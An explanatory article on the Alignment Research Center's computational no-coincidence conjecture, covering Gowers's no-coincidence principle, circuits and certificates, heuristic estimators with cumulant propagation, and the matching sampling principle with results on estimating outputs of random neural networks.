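# The computational no-coincidence conjecture as a question from AI alignment to complexity theorists

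## Background: coincidences in mathematics, circuits and certificates

The computational no-coincidence conjecture is an open problem in computational complexity theory, the study of how much work it takes to solve problems and to check solutions. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) formulated it in 2023 and published it in February 2025. ARC works on the theory of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. It believes that surprising behaviour in a neural network always has an explanation in the network's internal structure, and the conjecture states a similar belief in a form that complexity theorists could prove or refute.

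### Gowers's no-coincidence principle

The idea behind the conjecture comes from pure mathematics. Mathematicians accept a statement only once someone has proved it, but they hold strong opinions about unproved statements and need those opinions to decide which problems deserve years of work. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, asked in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (2023) where that confidence comes from.

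One of Gowers's examples is the number π. A number is normal if every digit makes up a tenth of its decimal expansion in the long run, every pair of digits a hundredth, and so on. Almost every mathematician expects π to be normal, but nobody has come near a proof. Nobody has even ruled out that the digits are all 0s and 1s from some point on. Computers have produced 62.8 trillion digits with no sign of a pattern. Gowers argues that if π were not normal, there would have to be a reason for the bias, and that almost every reason he can imagine would produce a bias that shows up clearly within the first million digits. He generalises the first of these claims into what he calls the no-coincidence principle: whenever an "apparently outrageous coincidence" turns up in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

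Gowers calls a coincidence "outrageous" only if it was very unlikely given what one expected beforehand and it has a simple description. The six digits of π starting at the 20th decimal place are 626433. That exact sequence had a one in a million chance but surprises nobody, whereas 000000 would have been surprising because it is so simple to describe. The number e^(π√163) meets both conditions. It equals 262537412640768743.99999999999925…, which is within a trillionth of a whole number. It is this close because number theorists can expand it as a series whose first two terms are the whole numbers 640320³ and 744, and whose remaining terms are all tiny.

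The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, the post that sets out the conjecture, gives a hypothetical example about π. If the digit 3 made up 11% of π's digits instead of 10%, there should be an explanation, though perhaps one well short of a proof.

The same post gives a real example, Chebyshev's bias. Every odd prime leaves remainder 1 or 3 on division by 4, and a classical theorem says that the two kinds are equally common in the long run, meaning that the ratio of their counts tends to 1. In 1853 Chebyshev noticed that the primes with remainder 3 nevertheless seem to stay ahead. Granville and Martin, in *Prime Number Races*, count 87 primes with remainder 3 against 80 with remainder 1 up to 1,000, 619 against 609 up to 10,000, and 4,808 against 4,783 up to 100,000. The primes with remainder 1 first take the lead at 26,861 and lose it almost at once. They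 regain it infinitely often, as Littlewood showed in 1914, but only for short stretches.

A short argument explains the gap. The number of primes plus half the number of squares of primes (with smaller terms for cubes and higher powers) behaves smoothly. Suppose that the two remainders share this quantity equally. The square of an odd prime always leaves remainder 1, so there should be fewer primes with that remainder, by about half the number of squares of odd primes. Up to 10,000 there are 24 such squares, so the predicted gap is 12, and the true gap is 10. Up to 100,000 there are 64, so the predicted gap is 32, and the true gap is 25.

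Chebyshev's bias still has no unconditional proof after more than 170 years, though its explanation takes only a paragraph. Rubinstein and Sarnak showed in 1994 that the primes with remainder 3 lead 99.59% of the time, measured on a logarithmic scale. Granville and Martin stress that this result rests on two unproved assumptions. One is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a statement about where certain functions connected with the primes take the value zero. The other is that no simple linear relations hold among the positions of those zeros. *Chebyshev's bias without linear independence* (Hayani, 2025) removes the second assumption by counting each prime p as 1/√p instead of 1. For that weighted count, the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis alone implies that remainder 3 leads for almost all cut-off points.

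Gowers justifies his principle only by long experience, and he says he finds it rather mysterious. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger, in *Opinion 90*, lists "every coincidence must have a reason" among the unproved and unprovable beliefs that most of his colleagues take for granted. The principle is easy to confuse with ordinary induction, as one reader did on the forum LessWrong, where ARC cross-posted *A computational no-coincidence principle*. A reply explained the difference using the digits of π. If 11% of the first million digits were 3s, induction would predict that the excess continues, whereas the no-coincidence principle predicts only that the excess has a reason, which might or might not make it continue.

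Nobody can prove or refute the principle as stated, because "outrageous" and "reason" have no exact meaning. ARC looked for a setting where both words could be defined exactly, and chose circuits.

### Circuits

A Boolean circuit is a network of simple components called gates that turns input bits into one or more output bits. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is, and a NOT gate flips its input. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. *Limitations of Noisy Reversible Computation* notes that the exact choice of gates hardly matters as long as the set is finite and universal, meaning that one can build every Boolean function from it.

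The rest of this background uses an example with three variables, x, y and z. Each is either true or false, so there are eight possible assignments. The clause (x OR y OR NOT z) is false only when x and y are false and z is true. There are eight clauses of this shape, and each is false for a different assignment. Joining seven of them with AND, leaving out (NOT x OR NOT y OR NOT z), gives a formula that is true only when all three variables are true. Adding the missing clause gives a formula that no assignment makes true. A formula is satisfiable if some assignment makes it true, so the seven-clause formula is satisfiable and the eight-clause formula is not.

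Each formula can be written directly as a circuit. The seven-clause formula takes 23 gates: 3 NOT, 14 OR and 6 AND. The eight-clause formula takes 26 gates, and its circuit outputs 0 on every input. Someone who saw only the outputs might take the zeros for a coincidence, but they follow from how the gates are connected.

Circuits are useful for studying coincidences because they can express so much mathematics. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody has proved it, but computers have confirmed it up to 4 × 10¹⁸, and the number of ways to write an even number as such a sum is close to what one would expect if the primes were distributed randomly. A counterexample would be an even number n for which n − p is never prime when p is prime, which Gowers calls a conspiracy.

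ARC expresses Goldbach's conjecture using a circuit C that takes five binary numbers as input: k, p, q, a and b. The circuit adds p and q, multiplies a by b, and outputs 1 if p + q = 2k and ab equals neither p nor q. It also has to check that p and q are greater than 1 and ignore any a or b below 2, since otherwise 1 × p would count as a factorisation of p. Goldbach's conjecture is then the claim that for every k > 1 there exist p and q such that, for all a and b, C(k, p, q, a, b) = 1. For example, when k = 5, choosing p = 3 and q = 7 gives output 1 for every a and b, whereas p = 4 and q = 6 fails at a = b = 2. Because each circuit has a fixed number of input wires, the conjecture is a claim about a whole family of circuits, one for each possible length of k.

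### Certificates, NP and coNP

To show that an even number is the sum of two primes, it is enough to give the pair, as in 1984 = 1979 + 5. Finding the pair may take some searching, but checking it is quick. Much of complexity theory is based on this difference.

An algorithm is quick, in the standard sense, if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that for some fixed polynomial P it takes at most P(n) steps on any input of size n. Long multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps, so it is quick. Trying every assignment to a formula with n variables is not quick, because there are 2ⁿ assignments, which for 300 variables is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

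A verifier is a polynomial-time algorithm that receives a claim and an extra string, the certificate, and either accepts or rejects. In the standard set-up, every true claim has a certificate of polynomial length that makes the verifier accept, and no certificate makes it accept a false claim. For the claim that the seven-clause formula is satisfiable, the certificate is "x, y and z all true", and the verifier substitutes these values and evaluates the formula. For a formula with a million variables, the certificate is a list of a million values. The class NP consists of the yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have certificates of this sort. ARC's conjecture also involves a verifier and an extra string, called advice, but the verifier may make some mistakes.

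To convince a verifier that the eight-clause formula is unsatisfiable, one can list all eight assignments to its three variables and the clause that each violates. With n variables, such a list has 2ⁿ lines. Some long formulas have short certificates. For example, if a formula with a million variables contains all eight clauses on some three of them, pointing to those eight clauses is enough. But nobody knows a kind of short certificate that works for every unsatisfiable formula.

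The class coNP consists of the problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. Satisfiability would be in coNP if every unsatisfiable formula had such a certificate. A few problems are known to lie in both NP and coNP. Gowers gives the example of whether a number n has a factor (other than 1) below some k. The certificate for a "yes" is such a factor, and the certificate for a "no" is the complete factorisation of n into primes. For example, 1001 = 7 × 11 × 13 shows that 1001 has no such factor below 7. The verifier must also check that the listed numbers are prime, which Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena showed how to do in polynomial time.

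Satisfiability is different because it is NP-complete, which means that a polynomial-time procedure can translate any problem in NP into a question about whether some formula is satisfiable. If every unsatisfiable formula had a short certificate of unsatisfiability, then every "no" answer to a problem in NP would have a short certificate too, and NP would equal coNP. Gowers calls this an extraordinary consequence, and most complexity theorists expect that the two classes differ.

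Translation can also show that a problem is hard. A problem is coNP-hard if every problem in coNP translates into it in polynomial time, and for this it is enough to translate the question "is this formula unsatisfiable?". This question translates into deciding whether two circuits compute the same function. One circuit is built from the formula, and the other always outputs 0. They agree on every input exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, as happens with the 26-gate circuit above. A fast method for comparing circuits would therefore also recognise unsatisfiable formulas quickly. *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete* (2013) starts from this fact and extends it to circuits that can run backwards. *Quantum Uncomputation of Clean and Dirty Ancilla Qubits* (2026) uses a similar translation for the problem of restoring a circuit's temporary work bits, turning a formula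 into a function that leaves its input unchanged exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

*Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) draws on the gap between finding and checking proofs to object to the usual picture of what mathematicians do. It compares Gowers's account of his profession with complexity theory's theorems on deduction and proof, and argues that the theorems make that picture look quite unreasonable.

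### Random functions and random circuits

Whether something is a coincidence depends on what we would expect from chance. One model of chance is a random function, where a coin toss decides the output for each of the 2ⁿ possible n-bit inputs. The probability that every output is 0 is 1 in 256 for three-bit inputs and 1 in 2¹⁰²⁴ for ten-bit inputs. By this standard, a circuit with ten input bits that always outputs 0 is an outrageous coincidence.

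Another model is a circuit whose gates and wiring are chosen at random, which can behave very differently. ARC points out that some of the most natural ways to draw a random circuit, such as stacking many layers of random gates, mostly yield circuits whose output is the same for every input. This happens because ordinary gates lose information. An AND gate with a 0 on one wire outputs 0 whatever is on the other, and once two inputs produce the same values on all the wires of a layer, they produce the same values in every later layer. After enough layers, nearly all inputs produce the same values, so a constant output from a deep random circuit is unsurprising.

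Reversible circuits avoid the merging. *Computational complexity and 3-manifolds and zombies* (2017) defines them as circuits in which every gate is a bijection, so that different inputs to a gate always give different outputs and every possible output occurs. The whole circuit therefore permutes its possible inputs. The standard example of a reversible gate is the Toffoli gate, which has three input and three output wires and flips the third bit when the first two are both 1. Given some extra wires, a reversible circuit of proportionate size can do the work of any ordinary circuit. Researchers also conjecture that no efficient test can distinguish random reversible circuits of modest depth from random permutations. That makes chance behaviour easier to estimate, which is why ARC states its conjecture for reversible circuits.

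### Why ARC wants explanations

ARC's interest in these questions comes from neural networks. A trained network such as GPT-4 has the very surprising property that its loss (a score for its errors) on the training data is far lower than a random network's. ARC wants to find the structure inside the network that explains this. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability also look for such structure, by trying to work out what the parts of a network do, but ARC wants an explanation of the whole network and does not require that people can understand it.

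The explanation is meant for an algorithm, much as a certificate is meant for a verifier. ARC hopes to use such explanations to flag outputs that a network produces through an unusual internal process (mechanistic anomaly detection) and to estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear in testing (tail risk estimation). ARC does not require the explanations to be understandable to humans, because it thinks it is unsafe to assume that people will be able to understand the most important structures.

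ARC expects complete explanations of this kind to exist because it applies Gowers's principle to networks as well as to the rest of mathematics. ARC found that some researchers shared this intuition and others did not, and that an informal claim gave them little to argue over, which is partly why it looked for a formal one. The LessWrong version of the post adds that ARC's belief in the conjecture is at least partly "load-bearing" for its belief in its research agenda.

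## Heuristic estimators and the presumption of independence

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) described the kind of explanation ARC was looking for, a year before ARC formulated the conjecture. It starts from a form of reasoning that mathematicians already use when they cannot find a proof, which the paper calls a heuristic argument. Such an argument combines ordinary deduction with a default assumption that two quantities are independent until someone points out a connection. Christiano, Neyman and Xu ask whether an algorithm could take account of heuristic arguments as reliably as a verifier checks proofs.

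### Twin primes

Someone who knows the average values E[X] and E[Y], but nothing about how X and Y are related, can still guess that E[XY] = E[X]E[Y]. For two events, this means multiplying their probabilities to estimate the probability that both happen. Christiano and colleagues call this default the presumption of independence. They credit a 2012 blog post by the mathematician Terence Tao, which is also the source of their main example.

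The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. Nobody has proved it. By the prime number theorem, a random whole number x up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, and the same is true of x + 2. The probability that both are prime is extremely hard to calculate, but the presumption of independence lets us multiply the two probabilities to get an estimate of 1/ln²N. This gives about N/ln²N pairs up to N, which grows without limit, so the argument supports the conjecture.

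Chance can make such an estimate wrong. Around 10,000, x and x + 2 have roughly a 1 in 100 chance of both being prime, so the method predicts about one twin prime pair between 10,000 and 10,100. There are four, starting with 10,007 and 10,009.

Overlooking a connection causes a larger error. The same method predicts N/ln²N pairs of primes of the form x and x + 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. The method gave probability 1 to the false claim that there are infinitely many such pairs. Probabilities of this sort account for uncertainty from chance, but not for the possibility that someone will later notice a connection.

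For twin primes, the connections that people have noticed change the estimate only a little. If x is an odd prime then x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. A prime x greater than 3 leaves remainder 1 or 2 on division by 3, and if the remainder is 1 then 3 divides x + 2. So the chance that 3 does not divide x + 2 is 1/2 instead of 2/3, which multiplies the estimate by 3/4. The prime 5 multiplies it by 15/16, and larger primes have smaller and smaller effects. Together these corrections raise the estimate by about 30%. The Hardy–Littlewood conjecture implies that no further correction matters in the long run, but until someone proves it, a new consideration could in principle overturn the whole estimate.

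Fermat's last theorem shows how drastically a heuristic estimate can be revised. It says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The presumption of independence gives a 2.8% chance of a solution for n = 4, and 0.005% for all n from 6 upwards taken together. For n = 3 it predicts a few solutions, very thinly spread, with probability 1, but there are none. An algebraic identity turns any solution for n = 3 into a larger one, and further analysis shows that every large solution arises in this way from a smaller one. So if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimated probability of a solution drops from 1 to 0. For a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴, the heuristic predicts infinitely many solutions, very sparsely spread. Euler conjectured in 1769 that there were none, and Noam Elkies showed in 1988 that he was wrong. The smallest solution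 has d = 422,481.

To see how widely the method applies, Christiano and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory, which then had 105 pages. They estimate that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than three quarters of the conjectures. They warn against taking this figure too seriously because they judged for themselves which arguments were convincing, and without a formal definition nobody can count how often equally convincing arguments support false claims.

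### What a heuristic estimator takes in and returns

A heuristic estimator takes a formal expression X for some number, together with a set of heuristic arguments π₁, …, πₙ, and returns a best guess at X. If X is 1 when a statement is true and 0 when it is false, the guess serves as a probability that the statement is true. A proof verifier can return "don't know" until it receives a proof, but an estimator must return a number even if it has received no arguments. It must also be able to combine several arguments. One proof settles a question, but heuristic arguments can conflict, as when Alice gives a reason to think a claim is true and Bob gives a reason to think it is false.

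The paper asks for six properties:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Estimates are linear, so that the estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- If someone can prove that X is at least 0, there is an argument that keeps the estimate at or above 0, whatever other arguments accompany it.
- Arguments that have nothing to do with X do not change the estimate.
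- Repeating or reordering arguments does not change it either.
- If no argument gives a reason to connect X and Y, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates.

The fourth and sixth properties are informal, because nobody has precisely defined "nothing to do with" or "a reason to connect", but they still rule out simple designs. Suppose an estimator returns the midpoint of the best provable upper and lower bounds on X. Let A and B be two bits with complicated definitions, about which nobody can prove anything. The estimator gives 1/2 for each of the four products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). Exactly one of these products equals 1, so their sum is 1, but the four estimates add up to 2. The estimator therefore violates linearity. It also gives 1/2 for AB, where presuming independence would give 1/4.

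Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. They deliberately did not require every extra argument to bring the estimate closer to the truth, though that sounds like a natural seventh property. Suppose A, B and C each equal +1 or −1, and the estimate of A + B + C starts at 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so a valid argument has made the estimate worse. Someone who wants to mislead can search for such arguments.

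The harder problem is to accept good arguments but reject spurious ones. ARC proposes testing estimators on cases where a large revision would astonish experts, such as the density of twin primes. For each case, there should be a formal version of the usual argument that keeps the estimate near the expected value, whatever other arguments the estimator receives. An estimator could pass any fixed list of cases by having the answers built in, so the test must include cases its designers have not seen.

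### Estimating what a circuit does

ARC tried this in the simple domain of circuits, where the quantity to estimate is the probability that a circuit outputs 1 when its input bits are random. The crudest method applies the presumption of independence at every gate. Each input is 1 with probability 1/2, an AND gate multiplies the probabilities on its two wires, and similar rules cover the other gates. ARC's example is a circuit with three inputs whose output is the XOR of two AND gates (an XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1). The method estimates that each AND gate outputs 1 with probability 3/8, and that the circuit does so with probability 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64. The true value is 16/64. The estimate is wrong because the two AND gates share an input, so they are not independent.

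A simpler case shows where the error comes from and how to repair it. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be random bits, and let a = x₁ AND x₂ and b = x₁ AND x₃. Each of a and b is 1 with probability 1/4, so if we presume they are independent, we estimate that both are 1 with probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. Noticing that both gates have x₁ as an input lets us correct this estimate to 1/8, because a and b are both 1 exactly when all three bits are 1.

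An algorithm can find the same correction by tracking covariances. The covariance of X and Y is E[XY] − E[X]E[Y], which is the error from presuming that X and Y are independent. Here a is the product x₁x₂ and b is x₁x₃, so their covariance is the variance of x₁ times the averages of x₂ and x₃, or 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/16. Adding this to the first estimate of 1/16 gives 1/8.

Covariances can miss connections as well. Let c = x₁ XOR x₂. Any two of x₁, x₂ and c are independent, so every covariance among them is zero, and an estimate that uses only averages and covariances gives 1/8 for the chance that all three are 1. In fact they are never all 1. The missing quantity is a third-order cumulant. Cumulants are a family of summary statistics in which the first-order ones are averages, the second-order ones are variances and covariances, and those of higher order measure what several variables do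 jointly beyond what the lower orders account for. Writing κ for a cumulant, the rule for a product of three variables is

E[XYZ] = κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z) + κ(X)κ(Y,Z) + κ(Y)κ(X,Z) + κ(Z)κ(X,Y) + κ(X,Y,Z).

For x₁, x₂ and c, the first term is 1/8, the next three are 0 and the last is −1/8, which gives the correct answer of 0.

Cumulant propagation, which the 2022 paper introduced for arithmetic circuits, repeats this calculation layer by layer from the inputs to the output, using each layer's cumulants to work out the next layer's. There are far too many cumulants to track them all, so the algorithm keeps some and presumes independence by treating the rest as zero. In this system, a heuristic argument is advice about which cumulants to keep.

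Christiano and colleagues were not satisfied with the result, because the estimated probabilities often fall outside the range from 0 to 1. For example, suppose that exactly one of three bits X, Y and Z is 1, with probability 1/3 for each. Each pair has covariance 0 − 1/9 = −1/9. Treating the third-order cumulant as zero then gives a negative estimate, 1/27 − 3/27 = −2/27, for the probability that all three are 1, even though each step of the calculation is reasonable.

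Such methods are most attractive when probabilities are tiny. Distinguishing a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² by testing random inputs would take about 2²⁵⁶ tests, but heuristic reasoning can often do it with a short calculation. For example, SHA-256 is a widely used function that scrambles data into 256 bits. Treating the inputs to every operation inside it as independent suggests that each input to the function has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of producing 256 zeros. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible 256-bit inputs, so the chance that at least one of them produces 256 zeros is about 63%. Finding a reason to change that estimate substantially would be a major discovery in cryptanalysis.

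### Errors that nobody can predict

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) looks for a requirement that would narrow the search for a heuristic estimator. It proposes that an estimator's errors should not be predictable from its own estimates, because predictable errors could be corrected.

Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, and so on through √120. With no further information, each digit has an expected value of 4.5, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the sixth digit of √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the sixth digit of √102 is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate is 78, the exact sum. Before receiving any proofs, the estimator should also give 90 as its estimate of what its estimate will be after the first proof, since anyone who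 expected that proof to raise the estimate should have raised it already.

In general, let Π be a set of arguments, let Π′ be a smaller set contained in it, and write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y from the arguments in Π. The requirement, which the authors call iterated estimation, is that

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

It resembles the law of iterated expectations in probability theory. A companion property, error orthogonality, says that the error in the estimate of Y, multiplied by an estimate of any other quantity X based on some of the same arguments, has an estimated value of zero. If that value were not zero, adding some multiple of the estimate of X would improve the estimate of Y.

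Both properties are hard to use as a guide because they refer to the estimator's estimates of its own output, which are difficult to analyse if the estimator is a complicated algorithm. An estimator could also satisfy iterated estimation, however poor its reasoning, by treating expressions of the form G(Y | Π) as a special case and returning the required value.

Christiano and colleagues therefore tried a replacement that does not involve self-reference. Given a known distribution of expressions Y and a second quantity X that might predict the errors, an estimate f(Y) is X-accurate if the average of (Y − f(Y)) × X over the distribution is zero. When X is the constant 1, this means only that the errors average to zero. However, accurate estimators can be hard to compute. For one natural problem, estimating the average product of several dependent, normally distributed variables, they proved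 that computing an accurate linear estimator is #P-hard. This means it is at least as hard as counting the assignments that satisfy a formula, which most complexity theorists believe is harder than finding one. They conjecture that computing any accurate estimator for this problem is intractable. Approximate accuracy is feasible under certain assumptions about X, but they left the general case open.

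### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC replaced its list of properties with a benchmark. The usual way to estimate a neural network's average output is to run it on many random inputs and average the results. ARC asked for an estimator that does at least as well in the same time. ARC's *Competing with sampling* says that the organisation previously had no standard for judging whether a method was good enough.

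Let M be an architecture, which is a family of functions such as neural networks of a given shape, and let θ be the parameters that pick out one member of the family. The function M_θ takes two inputs, a context c and a random string x, and returns a number. The aim is to estimate its average over x for a given c. The matching sampling principle says that for every architecture M there is an estimator G such that, for every θ, there is an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, with which G meets the following conditions for every tolerance ε > 0:

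1. G runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²), which means at most a constant factor more than it takes to run M_θ on 1/ε² inputs.
2. The squared difference between G(θ, π, c, ε) and the true average of M_θ(c, x) over x, averaged over random c, is at most ε² times the variance of M_θ(c, x) over x, also averaged over c.
3. G is mechanistic.

For example, if ε = 1/100, the estimator is allowed about as much time as 10,000 runs of the network, and its average squared error must be at most 1/10,000 of the variance. Sampling 10,000 inputs gives exactly this error on average.

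ARC's first version had no context c, so an explanation π could simply state the correct average, which G would copy. Adding c prevents this, because the same explanation has to serve for many different contexts. ARC asks only for accuracy on average over c, because c might encode an arbitrary program and π contains no information about any particular c. The limit on the length of π rests on the no-coincidence principle. ARC thinks that an object with far more structure than would fit in a description of its own size would itself be an outrageous coincidence.

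ARC uses an imagined circuit to explain why an estimator that cannot generalise from samples should keep up with one that can. The circuit has 100 input bits, and independence suggests an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 samples would reveal the gap. The gap may come from gates that share inputs, as in the example with a and b, and an explanation can then show this. Or perhaps only the first 10 input bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those bits. No explanation can account for the 49%, since it is an accident, but an explanation can identify the 10 bits that matter, and the estimator can then check all 1,024 combinations. If it has time for only 512, it checks those and assumes that half of the rest output 1. It then does only slightly better than sampling, which is why the principle states only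 that the estimator can match sampling.

Where there is more structure, the savings in samples can be much larger. Suppose a function outputs 1 only when three independent events occur, each with probability one in a million. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples, while observing all three events together would take about 10¹⁸.

An explanation is of little use if nobody can find it, so ARC also states a version about training. For every training algorithm that produces the parameters from a string of random choices, there should be an explaining algorithm that receives the same choices and produces an explanation in at most about the same time.

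### What "mechanistic" rules out

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", the third condition. Its working rule, repeated in a 2026 overview by one of its researchers, is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose an explanation suggests an average output of 0 and contains no other information about the function. The estimator then runs the function on 100 of its 2ⁿ inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimator returns 100/2ⁿ because it has no structural reason to revise its guess of 0 for the other inputs. If the function does always output 1, ARC believes that a short explanation of this exists, and the estimator may return 1 once it has received that explanation.

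The rule covers every part of a calculation. If two neurons are correlated on 100 sampled inputs, one may not conclude that they are correlated in general, even if the distribution the samples come from was worked out mechanistically. As the 2022 paper noted, using pseudorandom inputs instead of random ones makes no difference, because this still generalizes from examined cases to unexamined ones.

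ARC illustrates the rule with the Liouville function λ, which is +1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for numbers with an odd number, counting repeated factors. For example, λ(6) = λ(2 × 3) = 1 and λ(12) = λ(2 × 2 × 3) = −1. The task is to estimate the average of λ over all whole numbers up to 2³⁰, which is about a billion. Suppose someone evaluates λ at 1,000 of these numbers and gets +1 for 520 and −1 for 480. The values sum to 40, so the sampling estimate is 40/1,000 = 0.04.

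A mechanistic estimate starts from two heuristic assumptions: λ is +1 about half the time, and its values at different numbers are uncorrelated. The first makes the initial guess for the average 0. The second means that evaluating λ at one number gives no information about the others, so the 1,000 evaluations change only their own terms in the average, and the estimate becomes 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. If λ behaves like a long run of coin tosses, the true average is typically about 0.00003 away from zero, so the mechanistic estimate is off by about that much. An estimate from 1,000 samples is typically off by about 0.03.

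Mathematicians have proved the assumption about the average. According to ARC, the assumption about correlations remains unproved but would follow from the Riemann Hypothesis, the original case of the generalised hypothesis used to explain Chebyshev's bias. If the assumption about correlations were false, the mechanistic estimate could be very poor. ARC claims only that there would then be an argument explaining why, which one could give to the estimator as advice. The estimator may also choose its 1,000 numbers at random, as long as it does not use them as evidence about the rest.

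The summary of an ARC talk, *Low probability estimation*, suggests that the matching sampling principle might offer a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. At present, however, the principle itself relies on the undefined word "mechanistic". Anyone can measure an estimator's speed and accuracy, but whether it counts as mechanistic is still a matter of judgement.

### Random neural networks

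The strongest evidence for the principle concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). An MLP is a simple neural network in which each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed activation function to each result. The most common activation function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The width n is the length of the lists. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for estimating the average output of a network with random weights over normally distributed inputs. The algorithm uses the weights of the particular network and never runs the network on an input.

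In the first layer, a neuron's average output can be calculated exactly without sampling. If x₁ and x₂ are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, then z = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ is also normal with mean 0 and variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The average of ReLU(z) is then exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. In later layers, each neuron combines many outputs that depend on the same inputs and are no longer normal, so exact formulas are no longer available and cumulant propagation replaces them.

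The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the inputs, where every variance is 1 and every other cumulant is 0. At each matrix, it updates the cumulants exactly by multiplying the table of kth-order cumulants by k copies of the weight matrix. At each activation function, it replaces the function with the first few terms of its Hermite expansion, a series of polynomials suited to normal variables, and calculates approximate new cumulants from the old ones. At the output, it returns the mean. The user chooses K, the highest order of cumulant to keep. A larger K gives a smaller error in wide networks but takes longer.

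A straightforward version of this produces errors that are too large. The covariance between two different neurons is typically of order 1/√n, so the later terms in the series soon become negligible in a wide network. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which does not shrink with width, and neither does the error from cutting off the series. Wu and colleagues handle the terms with repeated neurons separately and more exactly, and for odd K they also track one summary number for the next order. In wide networks, the mean squared error then falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ. When they removed these two adjustments, the error stopped shrinking with width.

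The paper proves two theorems about networks of width n with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, averaging over random weights. To reach a mean squared error of order ε², sampling takes time of order n²/ε². The basic algorithm takes the same, provided that ε does not shrink faster than every power of 1/n. Storing its tables of cumulants in compressed form reduces this to order n/ε², provided also that ε² is at most of order 1/n². The theorems give no guarantee at any particular width, so the paper also measures performance. It counts floating-point operations and treats an estimate from about 17 billion samples per network as the true value.

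In ReLU networks of width 256, the compressed versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with 2 hidden layers and around 10 to 100 with 4. In some cases with 4 hidden layers the factor was over 100, and the algorithms stayed ahead across budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. With 8 hidden layers, they fell behind sampling once K reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random choice, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10. Results with GELU and tanh activations were similar to those with ReLU.

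The algorithm had a larger advantage on rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last activation function so that the output was the probability that a value exceeds 3, and compared the algorithm with 5,695 samples, which take about the same amount of computation. Sampling is worse than always guessing zero once the probability falls below about 1 in 5,695. The algorithm's relative error stayed under 30% at probabilities a hundred times smaller than that, and it beat every other method they tried until the probabilities were nearly ten thousand times smaller.

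The same technique also trained an MLP of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. It was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the method has good guarantees only for random weights, and training makes weights less random. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the algorithms use less arithmetic than sampling but often take longer to run, because ARC has not yet optimised them for real hardware.

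ARC has also matched sampling on other random problems. One is to estimate the probability that a random vector has a non-negative dot product with every vector in a randomly chosen list, which amounts to how often a one-layer ReLU network outputs all zeros. ARC's method multiplies in a factor for each vector, one at a time, and after each step replaces the product with the best low-degree polynomial approximation. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers this problem, along with estimating the number of assignments that satisfy a random formula and the permanent of a random matrix, which is a sum of products like the determinant but without the minus signs.

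### What remains unproved

Nobody has proved the matching sampling principle in general. The cases that ARC has solved are easier because the weights, vectors or formulas are random. In the terms of the principle, the random object is the context c and θ is empty, so there is nothing to explain. These cases support the claim that independence assumptions work well where there is no hidden structure, but they do not yet test the claim that structure always has a short and usable explanation.

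Even for random MLPs, the proofs cover only polynomial activation functions, though Wu and colleagues believe more work would extend them to general ones. Nobody knows how to match sampling when the depth grows without limit, or when the width stays fixed and the tolerance shrinks towards zero. ARC expects recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights at every step, to be much harder, because they can carry out any computation and interesting structure is far more likely to arise in them by chance. ARC has since launched its White-Box Estimation Challenge with AIcrowd, a machine-learning contest platform, in which outsiders can try to improve on ARC's algorithms for random MLPs.

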